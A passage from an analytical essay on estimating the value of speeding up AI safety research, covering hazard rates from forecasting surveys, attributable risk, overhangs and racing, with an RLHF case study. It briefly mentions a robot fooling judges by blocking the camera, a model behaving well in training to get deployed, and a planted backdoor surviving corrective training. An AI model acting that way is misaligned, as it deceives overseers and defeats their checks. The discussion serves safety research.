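Systems should be weighted by their share of the risk rather than counted equally. If a tenth of the hospitals handle half of the dangerous prescriptions, adoption at those hospitals should count for half. For some harms, even weighting by use is misleading. If four of five public models resist jailbreaks, a determined attacker can use the fifth, so most of the benefit may arrive only when the last capable model has the property. If the danger comes when one company lets an AI system run its data centres,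 only that company's adoption of the method by then matters.

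## The risk per year while the property is missing

The calculation multiplies the gap by a yearly risk, but forecasters usually estimate the chance that something happens by a certain date. If that chance is P over T years and the danger stays constant, then:

Hazard rate = −ln(1 − P) / T.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at 1 in 10, meaning a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Spread evenly, that is −ln(0.9)/100, or about 0.1% a year. If all of the risk falls within one decade, it is about 1% a year during that decade. An eighteen-month gap would then contain about 1.6 percentage points of risk if it fell within the decade and none if it fell outside, compared with 0.16 points under the even spread. These figures are upper limits on what a project could prevent, because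 no single safety property would remove all the danger from AI.

Ord's figure also includes doubt about whether powerful AI will arrive within the hundred years. According to a comment on *existential risk from ai survey results*, he thought there was a substantial chance that it wouldn't. If that chance were one half, the risk given arrival within the century would be 20%. A planner who expects powerful AI within ten years should then use about 2.2% a year for that decade.

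### Rates from a forecasting panel

When forecasters give probabilities for several dates, a planner can calculate a separate annual rate for each period. If the chance is P1 by the first date and P2 by the second, the rate between them is ln[(1 − P1)/(1 − P2)] divided by the number of years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports such probabilities from May and June 2026. Its panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

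| Period | Yearly rate, slow progress | Yearly rate, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% | 0.11% |

The rates are rough because the conversion treats the panel's medians as one person's estimates. But spreading the 10% for 2100 evenly over the years would give 0.14% a year, which would understate the risk in a gap before 2030 by more than a third.

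The panel also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) gave it 70%, and members of the public gave it 35%. The experts' figure converts to 3.9% a year. Dividing 62% by the number of years gives only 2.5%, because division works well only for small probabilities.

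The panel's rate is a useful check on invented numbers. The pharmacy example assumed a 4% yearly chance of a dosing disaster that kills at least ten patients. The panel's rate for a somewhat larger event is about the same but covers every use of AI in the world, so 4% is probably much too high for a single use in hospitals.

### Why published estimates differ

Much of the disagreement between surveys comes from differences in their questions. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would lead to a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. For 18 of them, the average estimate was at least 10%. A 10% chance over that period is 2.1% a year for a single kind of risk, about ten times the forecasting panel's rate for all AI catastrophes combined under rapid progress.

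MIT defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The forecasting panel's catastrophe requires more than 800 million deaths. Its smaller disaster has the same $100 billion threshold as MIT's catastrophe, and the panel's answers imply only about a 15% chance of one by 2031. If MIT's 18 risks were independent, its estimates would imply at least an 85% chance that one or more of them turned catastrophic within the five years. Intangible harms may explain some of the difference, and one event could count under several of MIT's risks. The two groups of experts may also disagree.

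AI researchers disagree widely even when they answer the same question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 1,321 researchers' estimates of existential risk from AI. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A planner who gives every respondent equal weight should use the mean, although a minority of very high estimates raises it. The planner also needs an end date to convert the total risk into a risk per year. The median works out at 0.05% a year over a century and 0.26% a year over twenty years.

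Disagreement can be larger still for the worst outcomes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives yearly probabilities for genetically engineered pandemics, using forecasts from superforecasters and experts in the field. The experts' probability for a pandemic that kills between 1% and 10% of humanity is seven times the superforecasters'. For human extinction, it is more than a hundred times as high (0.0228% a year compared with 0.0002%). When forecasts differ this much, the choice of forecasters can change a project's value far more than any plausible error in T0.

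Asking language models does not solve the problem. Their estimates have a mean of 10.2%, and the middle 90% fall between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. But the models were trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared estimates from human experts with estimates from language models playing the part of experts. When the human experts considered more capable AI, their estimates left more room for extreme losses, which makes sense because nobody has observed such systems yet. The language models' estimates showed no clear pattern like this.

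None of these sources gives a yearly rate for one missing safety property. Organisers ask about a type of harm, such as an epidemic or a cyberattack, and each type depends on many properties of the AI system and on other factors.

### The share that one property would remove

The closest published example of an attributable risk is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and was 0.4% if a package of safeguards was also in place.

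The whole package would therefore reduce the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, about two-thirds of the total. The package had three parts: safeguards against jailbreaks, a requirement that developers keep the most advanced models' parameters private, and a requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. The forecast for the package does not show how much jailbreak resistance alone would reduce the risk.

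The separate shares don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose most attackers would need both instructions from an AI model and DNA from a supplier. Blocking either would stop those attacks, so jailbreak resistance alone might reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.5%, and screening alone might do the same. Each safeguard would then account for 0.75 of the 0.85 points, or 88%, for a total of 176%. The same problem arises when a smoker who worked with asbestos gets lung cancer, because avoiding either smoking or asbestos might have prevented it.

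The shares can also add up to much less than 100%, because two measures might remove most of the risk together but hardly change it alone. For example, jailbreak resistance achieves little if attackers can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards, and keeping parameters private achieves little if anybody can jailbreak the models companies offer online.

A planner should therefore ask what the property would add to the other safeguards likely to exist during the gap. If governments will already require DNA screening, jailbreak resistance lowers the annual risk from 0.5% to 0.4% in this example. Bringing it forward by eighteen months is then worth 0.15 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points without screening. If a funder pays for both safeguards, it should value them together, or value the second on the assumption that the first succeeds, because adding their separate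 values would count most of the benefit twice.

It is equally hard to say how much of the risk is attributable to AI. Under rapid progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own. Someone in the first group will count an engineered pandemic as an AI risk if the attackers used a chatbot at any stage, even if they would have succeeded without it. But the attributable risk includes only catastrophes that the safety property would have prevented.

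Without a direct forecast, a planner can estimate the attributable risk from the total risk. The panel's figure for the total is 0.2% a year under rapid progress. If 30% of those catastrophes would involve a jailbroken model, and better resistance would have prevented 50% of those, the attributable risk is 0.03% a year, and an eighteen-month speed-up avoids 0.045 percentage points of risk. A catastrophe of this size kills at least 800 million people, so the speed-up saves at least 360,000 lives in expectation. The 30% and the 50% are guesses, and nobody seems to have good evidence for either.

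### Harms that happen often enough to count

For lesser harms, records can replace some of the guessing. Suppose 400 hospitals use an AI assistant for a year, and investigators trace three serious overdoses to its false answers. The rate is 0.75 serious overdoses per hundred hospitals per year. With only three cases, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.15 to 2.2, but it is still narrower than the range of estimates for existential risk.

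One widely reported incident is a much weaker basis for a rate. A single incident in one year is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 a year. The estimate is also likely to be too high if the planner started counting because the incident happened. Even if a year passes with no incidents, the true rate could still be three a year, since about one year in twenty would have none at that rate.

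Larger counts have other problems. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. This total includes only reported losses and does not show which crimes involved AI or whether a safer model would have stopped them. The rate is also changing quickly. The forecasting panel's median expert expects reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

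The $24 billion difference compares two speeds of AI progress, so it isn't the risk attributable to a safety property either. Safer models would prevent only part of the additional crime. Many respondents expected deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the losses, and a criminal who cannot get one model to write a message may use another or write it themselves. If a property prevented 2% of reported losses, bringing it forward by eighteen months from the start of 2028 would save about $1.5 billion, based on the panel's estimate of that year's losses under rapid progress.

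### If scale fixes the problem before models are dangerous

Even if all of this is right, the gap may contain little catastrophic risk. Weak models can give bad medical advice, but they cannot design a pandemic or take over a company's computers. If scaling produces a safety property while models are still weak, getting that property earlier prevents no catastrophe, however dangerous later models are.

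The arithmetic supports this objection. Call the date at which deployed systems become capable of causing the catastrophe the danger date. Only the part of the gap after the danger date counts:

Exposed gap = T0 − (the later of T1 and the danger date), or zero if that is negative.

Suppose research would deliver jailbreak resistance in January 2028, scale would deliver it in July 2029, and the attributable risk is 0.1% a year once models are dangerous.

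| Danger date | Exposed gap | Catastrophe risk avoided |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 (before T1) | 18 months | 0.15 points |
| January 2029 (between T1 and T0) | 6 months | 0.05 points |
| January 2031 (after T0) | None | None |

If the danger date is equally likely to fall at any time from January 2027 to January 2033, the average exposed gap is about five months. A planner who assumed that current models were dangerous would overstate the benefit more than threefold.

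The objection is most convincing when the property comes from the same knowledge that makes a model dangerous. For example, a model that can plan a sophisticated attack has probably already learned that cold weather doesn't cause colds. The objection is much weaker for resistance to prompt injection, which doesn't seem to improve much with scale alone, so T0 may fall long after the danger date or never arrive.

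It is also hard to predict when the danger will begin. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched such a team in April 2025. The median expert had said this ability would raise the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Anyone who had put off work on safeguards because the danger seemed at least five years away would have been relying on a wrong forecast.

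But a good test score does not prove that a model gives people a dangerous ability. The company Active Site ran a randomised trial in 2025 to see whether access to language models made people better at laboratory work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the trial's results. The danger date could therefore be later than the virology test results suggest, and a planner should give it a wide range.

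Governments or companies may also hold back a dangerous model because it lacks the property. The median expert on the forecasting panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, though only after their release. If officials would have blocked the model while the property was missing, people would not have faced its full risk, and part of the research's benefit is that they can use the model sooner.

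Even when the exposed gap is zero, the hospitals benefit from fewer dosing errors. The objection applies only to the catastrophic part of the value, so a planner should keep separate totals for catastrophes and ordinary harms.

### Risk per step of capability

When progress speeds up, a yearly rate is a poor way to measure risks that arise with each step in capability, because more steps happen each year. A planner can instead count the risk per step, as in Gan's model.

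For example, suppose scale will deliver a property once the best model has gained 21 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the top score has recently risen by 14 points a year. A project will deliver the property in six months, and each point gained without the property carries an attributable risk of 0.1%. At the current pace, the best model gains 7 points before the project finishes and another 14 before scale would have delivered the property, so the project avoids 1.4 percentage points of risk. If progress doubles to 28 points a year, the best model gains 14 points before the project finishes and another 7 before scale would have delivered the property, so the project avoids 0.7 percentage points.

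A planner who used a fixed rate of 1.4% a year would get the first answer right. In the second case, the gap is only three months, so the planner would calculate 0.35 points. That is half the correct figure, because faster progress shortens the gap but also makes each month of it more dangerous.

The risk per step may not be constant either. Forecasters on the panel, both optimists and pessimists, thought that faster progress would make each step more dangerous because governments and society would have less time to adapt. We can't tell from their estimates how much more dangerous, because the rapid scenario also has much more capable AI by 2030 than the slow one. The twelvefold difference in risk before 2030 therefore combines the effects of speed and capability.

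The choice of unit also matters. Forecasters in the wet-lab study expected the chance of a human-caused outbreak to only double if a later trial found that language models improved people's performance fivefold. A planner who assumed that risk rises in proportion to measured ability would greatly overstate the danger. For state risks, such as jailbreaks of a public model, time matters even if the model never improves.

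### How fast safety work lowers the danger

A planner who cannot estimate the attributable risk of one property might look for a general rate at which safety research reduces the risk from AI. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence uses such a rate. If the chance of catastrophe at launch is p0 today, and safety work reduces it by a fraction g each year, then after t years it is:

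p0 × (1 − g)^t.

Bostrom did not estimate g. He tried values from 0% to 99% a year, and described some of his more extreme assumptions as perhaps unrealistic. The value of a speed-up depends heavily on g. Suppose the launch date is fixed and the chance of catastrophe on that date would be 20%. Research that brings all safety progress forward by eighteen months lowers that chance by 0.3 percentage points if g is 1%, by 2.9 points if g is 10%, and by 12.9 points if g is 50%.

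In a more detailed version, the rate changes over time. Bostrom argues that researchers will learn much faster once they can study the actual system, and that progress will slow again after they solve the easier problems. In Bostrom's example scenarios, risk falls by 5% or 10% a year until researchers can study the system. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If the five-year rate is 5%, an initial risk of 20% would drop to 13.9% after the period of fastest progress and to 10.5% after the next year, but would still be 8.1% after another five years.

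On these assumptions, the timing of a speed-up matters as much as its length. Bringing safety progress forward by three months lowers the launch risk by about a quarter of its value if those months fall entirely within the first burst, but by only half a percent if they fall in the final phase. Bostrom's reasoning for a burst is plausible, but the 70% is an assumption, not evidence of a real project's value. The rate also covers all safety work, so the planner would still need to estimate a jailbreak project's share of the decline.

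### What an avoided percentage point is worth

Preventing extinction in 2029 is worth less if humanity is likely to become extinct in 2060 for another reason. Thorstad models this in *High risk, low reward*, assuming that every century of human existence has the same value v and that humanity faces the same extinction risk r each century. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth 0.01 × v/r. That is a twentieth of a century's value if the risk is 20% a century, and five centuries' value, or a hundred times more, if the risk is 0.2%.

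This can cancel out the effect of a higher hazard rate. In the earlier example, a property that lowered the hazard rate from 2% to 1.5% a year arrived eighteen months early, which avoided about 0.75 percentage points of risk. If the risk is extinction and the 1.5% rate then continues indefinitely, humanity survives for another 67 years on average in the cases where the research saved it, so the research adds about half a year to humanity's expected survival. If both hazard rates were twice as high, the research would avoid 1.5 points of risk, but humanity would survive only 33 more years on average in those cases, so the gain would again be about half a year.

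The usual reply is that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", a period of high risk that ends once people learn to manage dangerous technologies. In Thorstad's model, the value of reducing risk then depends on both the length of that period and the risk afterwards. For example, cutting a 20% risk this century to 18% is worth 160 centuries of human life if the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.01% a century. With the same later risk, it is worth 3 centuries if the perils last twenty centuries. If they last two centuries but the later risk is 1% a century, it is worth 1.6 centuries.

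Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Greater wisdom and better institutions might help, but probably not enough to reduce the risk by several orders of magnitude. New safety technologies can also create dangers, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

AI could end the time of perils. Bostrom argues that an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. Thorstad mentions a similar argument but leaves it aside as too large for the paper. This version of the time of perils argument is the most relevant to valuing AI safety research, because much of the danger from AI may come from a one-time transition. The forecasting panel's estimates give it limited support. Under rapid progress, the panel's catastrophe rate halves after 2050, but the resulting 0.11% a year is still about 10% a century.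 That rate covers disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, so the rate for extinction should be lower.

Even a small chance of a safe period can greatly raise the expected value of preventing extinction. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% a century and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% a century from the next century onwards. In Thorstad's simple model, preventing extinction this century is worth 5 centuries in the first case and 10,000 in the second, so its expected value is about 1,000 centuries. Nearly all of that comes from the unlikely case, so the result depends on whether 10% is a reasonable guess.

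Later risk matters less when a planner compares two projects that would prevent the same catastrophe at about the same time. It changes the value of both by the same factor, so the one that reduces the risk of that catastrophe by more percentage points is still better. Later risk matters much more when the alternative is to spend the money on reducing dosing errors or poverty, because those benefits do not depend on humanity surviving for thousands of years.

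## Effects that last beyond the gap

The calculation stops at T0 because from then on systems have the property with or without the research. But a project also changes what other researchers can do, how widely companies deploy their systems, and how quickly those systems become dangerous. These effects can add a lot to the value of a speed-up, or cancel it.

### Research that has to happen in order

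The alignment researcher Nate Soares distinguishes parallel work, which more people can finish sooner, from serial work, which takes a fixed number of years however many people join. In his toy model, aligning AGI (AI that can do most of what people can) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Nine hundred of them divide into five-year pieces that 180 people could do side by side. The other hundred form four 25-year pieces, which hiring more people cannot shorten. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves all four pieces unfinished, even if the 900 person-years of parallel work get done in return.

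Soares puts observing the behaviour of current models near the parallel end and work that needs new concepts near the serial end. He relies mostly on examples from mathematics and physics, such as general relativity. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed with Soares's view of alignment as serial and capabilities research as parallel, and said Soares had not really given evidence for it. He was commenting on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post by the AI safety company Conjecture. Soares's view does seem weakly supported as a claim about the whole field, but a planner only needs to know whether the next step in one line of research can't start until this result is available.

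Suppose a company wants an AI system it can trust to run its data centres without human approval. Researchers first need a detector that shows when a model is hiding something, then a training method that uses the detector, and then a system trained with that method. Each step takes two years. If work starts in January 2027, the detector is ready in January 2029, the training method in January 2031 and the system in January 2033.

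A project that delivers the detector in January 2028 brings the system forward to January 2032, provided the other teams can start early too. If the detector alone removes 0.05% of risk a year, the project's value under the basic formula is 0.05 percentage points. If the finished system removes another 0.4% a year, getting it a year early adds 0.4 points, which the basic formula doesn't include.

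The year gained can also be lost at a later step, because each step starts only when everything it needs is available. If the training method also needs a more capable model that nobody will have until January 2029, work on the method starts when it would have started anyway, and the system still arrives in 2033. If that model arrives in July 2028, six months of the gain remain. Scaling might also produce a trustworthy system by 2031, in which case the early detector does not bring the final date forward.

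If more people can share the work of developing the training method, a funder could also have saved a year by doubling the team, so the early detector is worth no more than the extra salaries. If the steps have to be done one after another, no amount of hiring would have saved that year.

### Tools, people and evidence

The pharmacy project leaves behind its test questions, people who know how to write them, and a record of the training methods that failed. Each of these has its own default date. If another group would have written equally good questions by 2031, the project gets credit for them only until then. Suppose that before 2031 the questions help two later projects finish four months earlier each, and that each of those projects, once finished, would remove 0.3 percentage points of risk a year. The questions are then worth another 0.2 percentage points.

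Safety knowledge can keep reducing risk after the gap closes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion to the paper on compute allocation, models safety knowledge as lowering the hazard at every later level of capability. In that model, a year of safety research at the baseline level cuts all later hazard by about 64%, and a month cuts it by about 8%. These figures come from fitting the model to a scenario, so they only illustrate the mechanism.

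A project's value depends on whether it adds knowledge or only delivers it early. Suppose the hazard rate is 2% a year and the project removes 8% of it. If other researchers would have learned the same thing eighteen months later, the project avoids 0.24 percentage points of risk. If nobody else would have learned it for ten years, the short formula gives 1.6 points.

### Safer products that people trust more

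A safety improvement can increase harm by changing how people use a system. If an assistant's false-answer rate falls from four in a thousand to one in a thousand, a fourfold increase in use brings the number of false answers back to where it was. Less checking can also cancel the improvement. If pharmacists used to catch 90% of the false answers and now catch only 60%, 0.4 false answers per thousand reach patients both before and after. More use may still be good if the assistant replaces people who made more mistakes.

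For catastrophic risks, *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from deploying it but not safe enough for everyone else. In an invented example, deployment would earn a company $10 billion and benefit its users by another $15 billion, while a catastrophe would cost the company $100 billion and the world as a whole $5 trillion. The company gains from deployment if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but the world gains only if it is below 0.5%.

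If the chance is 15%, the company keeps the system off the market. A safety project that cuts it to 5% makes deployment profitable, so the world faces a 5% risk it would otherwise have avoided. Further work that cuts the chance to 0.2% would make deployment good for everyone. Binder's reckless actor, who launches as soon as a system seems just safe enough, creates the same problem.

This argument depends on the company not deploying the system at a 15% risk. If the company would have deployed it anyway, cutting the risk to 5% is a large benefit. The argument is strongest for a cautious developer, or one that a regulator can stop, and weakest when developers are racing each other. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing as one remedy, because a government could block a deployment that is profitable for the developer but too risky for society.

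Racing companies may respond to better safety research by going faster. In Gan's scenario, three companies compete for a commercial prize, and each weighs its chance of winning against its own share of the added danger. Making safety research 25% more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept their original speed. But because speed now adds less danger, they raise the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50% to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across the improvements in safety research that Gan tried, the faster race cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. That range illustrates how large the response could be, since Gan set the strength of the competition to reproduce an assumed speed.

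Safety work can also hide faults that it does not fix. Guest and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead fooled the people judging it by putting its hand between the object and the camera. A more capable system might behave well during training to get deployed. In Canale's backdoor experiment, ordinary corrective training left a hidden fault in place, although a person had planted that fault.

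Even a real fix may give false assurance if it works only on current systems. Microsoft could apparently have used existing techniques to make its 2023 Bing chatbot, also called Sydney, less openly hostile. Guest and colleagues think the world may be better off because it didn't, since the episode alerted people to alignment problems without doing much harm, and the techniques might not have worked on more capable systems. A planner who accepts this reasoning should subtract something from a project's value for every warning it removes. But a warning helps only if people learn the right lesson from it, and if the warning came from a bad assistant, patients would be harmed.

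If the developer itself has bad intentions, a system that follows the developer's wishes more reliably is more dangerous. Guest and colleagues still judge alignment work very beneficial overall, because they expect governments and funders can reduce these problems enough.

### Bringing dangerous capability forward

Safety research can speed up AI progress. A more reliable model earns more money for the next training run and is more useful to the people developing its successor. Interpretability research, which studies how a network works internally, helped inspire one team's work on models that handle longer texts. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental insights matter much, because so many people are already trying to make models more capable.

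*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* expresses more concern about projects that deliberately improve skills useful for safety research, such as reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can check. Ordinary AI research needs many of the same skills. Asking a model to think step by step, which looked like a harmless way to get better answers, led to reasoning models. The post also argues that it is inconsistent to claim both that such a project will easily improve these skills and that it cannot speed up the leading companies because they have already found all the easy gains. It argues that these projects take unnecessary risks when other safety work looks equally promising, but it does not claim that they are harmful on balance.

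To include the acceleration, a planner subtracts its cost from the benefit of the speed-up:

Net risk avoided ≈ (attributable risk × gap) − (risk added per month of acceleration × months of acceleration).

A month of acceleration does harm mainly because the world loses a month of preparation. Suppose a project brings jailbreak resistance forward by a year, and the attributable risk is 0.5% a year. The project also makes models more useful, which brings the launch of a far more powerful system forward by a month. The chance of catastrophe at that launch would have been 20%, and preparation of all kinds lowers this chance by a tenth each year. Launching a month early raises it by about 0.18 percentage points. The project therefore avoids 0.32 points of risk instead of 0.5, and a little under three months of acceleration would cancel the whole benefit. The gap is still a year, because the default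 date assumes a world without the project, and so without its acceleration.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the world is preparing.

| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Cost of launching a month early | Net risk avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 points | 0.48 points |
| 10% | 0.18 points | 0.32 points |
| 50% | 1.2 points | −0.7 points |

Gan calculates a similar quantity, the value of a month, which is the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. It is 8.3% in the racing scenario, so an extra month of acceleration would raise the probability of catastrophe by about two percentage points. In a world that dangerous, the safety property would probably be worth more too. The value of a month can be negative, because delay gives researchers more time to learn but also exposes people to existing systems for longer. If researchers learn nothing in the extra time,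 delay only adds risk, and a project that speeds up progress has a second benefit instead of a drawback.

Christiano's comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* include a rough estimate for the whole safety field, based on three guesses:

- There are between 1% and 10% as many safety researchers as AI researchers.
- If safety researchers ignore the problem, they speed up capabilities about 10% as much as they would by working on capabilities directly.
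- A month of faster capabilities does about ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety research does good.

Multiplying the three figures gives a harm equal to 1% to 10% of the value of safety work. Christiano's own estimate was nearer 1%, because AI progress also depends on other things, such as chips and experience with products. He thought others in the field put the second figure at around 100%, or even 1,000% for good alignment work. At 100%, the harm would be 10% to 100% of the benefit, and at 1,000% it would equal or exceed the benefit. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much a typical safety project helps capabilities, on which guesses differ a hundredfold. Avoiding every topic that might help capabilities would also do harm. Christiano guessed that giving up 30% of safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety work by 30%.

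### Closing a capability gap early

Conjecture argued that even a small advance in capabilities now can bring dangerous AI much closer, because progress compounds. One commenter answered that if progress is exponential, compounding doesn't increase the time gained. If capability doubles every year, a sudden 6% improvement brings every later milestone forward by one month, whether it is two years away or twenty. In that case, the planner only has to estimate how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same advance.

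Some advances may not bring later milestones forward even by that much. A capability overhang is a gap between what existing models can do and what people have got them to do. If nobody closes the gap now, someone may close it suddenly later, when models are more dangerous and society has less time to adapt. Christiano found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because building up investment, computing power and expertise takes time. The world would lose a year now and get half a year back later. The acceleration breaks even if time later is worth twice as much as time now, and is beneficial if it is worth more.

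Christiano nonetheless judged in 2023 that faster progress was probably harmful on balance, though he thought it had been beneficial until about the time of GPT-3. His argument suggests that acceleration does less harm, but does not show that speeding up AI is a good idea today. In the jailbreak example, if a month of acceleration now brings the launch forward by only two weeks, the loss falls from 0.18 points to 0.09.

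Conjecture replied that closing an overhang and discovering a new capability are the same activity, and that both bring the danger closer. Its example was step-by-step prompting, which a small group around the game AI Dungeon knew about for some years before it became widely known. Conjecture thought this delay had slowed AI progress considerably, while Christiano thought it had made almost no difference. A commenter from the research group AI Impacts said the group had found no sign in its preliminary, unpublished data on past technologies that large advances led to slower progress afterwards. This is weak evidence against Christiano's half-year figure, because the dataset was small and the analysis informal.

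### Which effects a planner can estimate

The effects closest to the project are the easiest to measure. A planner can ask the next team what it is waiting for, count the projects that use a tool and measure the time it saves them, and compare how often pharmacists check answers before and after an improvement. The harm from acceleration is much less certain, but a planner can still calculate how many months of acceleration would cancel the project's benefit and judge whether the project could plausibly cause that much.

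For some effects, only the sign is reasonably clear. Training people who stay in safety research is good, and persuading a regulator that a dangerous system is safe is bad, but nobody seems to have measured how much either changes the risk. A planner can list these effects separately from the total, because including invented numbers would make the total look more precise than it is.

It can even be unclear whether a lasting effect is good or bad. Partial safety improvements help if a company was going to deploy anyway, but do harm if they lead a cautious company to deploy when it otherwise wouldn't, so the planner needs to know how much risk that company will accept. Whether closing an overhang is good or bad depends on how much time the world gets back later and how well people would use that time.

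## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a test case

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. People compare two of the system's answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and the system is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Before RLHF, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning, in which the system learns to imitate good answers that people wrote. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, starting with conversations in which its trainers played both the user and the assistant. Ryan Lowe, who led OpenAI's work on using RLHF in products, said on a podcast from the software company Arize that written examples can change a model's behaviour drastically, while RLHF allows finer adjustments.

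RLHF is a good test of the method because researchers developed it for safety reasons, companies then adopted it widely, and people close to the work have argued in public about what would have happened without it.

### From a blog post to ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano dates his first post on the subject to 2015. He joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered starting with feedback generated by a program. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. The result was *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots.

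Christiano hoped to have a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but a prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 and built a larger team in 2018. That team published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). It could change the style of a model's writing with very little human data, but its summarising models were essentially "smart copiers". Christiano says his original schedule was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

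A follow-up paper improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021. Lowe's team used the method to train InstructGPT, which OpenAI made the default model for outside developers in January 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

### When RLHF would have arrived anyway

RLHF is a method, so a planner first has to choose a safety property that RLHF delivers. Suppose the property is that an assistant follows instructions and almost never insults or threatens its users. InstructGPT is a reasonable choice for T1, which puts the direct date in January 2022.

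If scaling had been the only alternative to RLHF, T0 would have been about three years later. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT's gain at following instructions was equivalent to using more than 3,900 times as much compute. At fifteenfold growth a year, effective compute takes about three years to increase that much. But InstructGPT also learned from written examples, so RLHF accounts for only part of the gain, and other teams could have developed RLHF themselves.

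Christiano thinks others would have developed RLHF without him. He wrote that it was "definitely going to be done sooner or later", and in an October 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast he called his contribution "mostly a case of acceleration". The 2017 paper cites several earlier attempts to train systems on human preferences and ratings, which supports his view. Christiano also expected that John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, would have built RLHF or something equally good. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and moved to language models after GPT-3 succeeded.

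Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He said that a year and a half passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without any other company focused on capabilities building its own RLHF system. The gap was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also discounted Schulman, because Schulman cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if convinced that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have avoided it, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

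DeepMind had also worked on learning from preferences since about 2017, but its researchers co-wrote the 2017 paper with Christiano's team, so it isn't an independent case either. Habryka's evidence shows that nobody else was close to finishing before ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence of how fast others would have moved once chatbots started to make money, and Christiano claimed that others would have done the work "later when it mattered".

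Christiano and Habryka did not give dates, but the size of the gap depends heavily on them. Suppose a rival had started when GPT-3 came out in mid-2020. OpenAI took about five years to get from Christiano's arrival to InstructGPT. If the rival had taken equally long, it would have finished in mid-2025, three and a half years after InstructGPT. If better models and tools had let it finish in two years, the gap would have been about six months.

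### Supervised fine-tuning and the Bing chatbot

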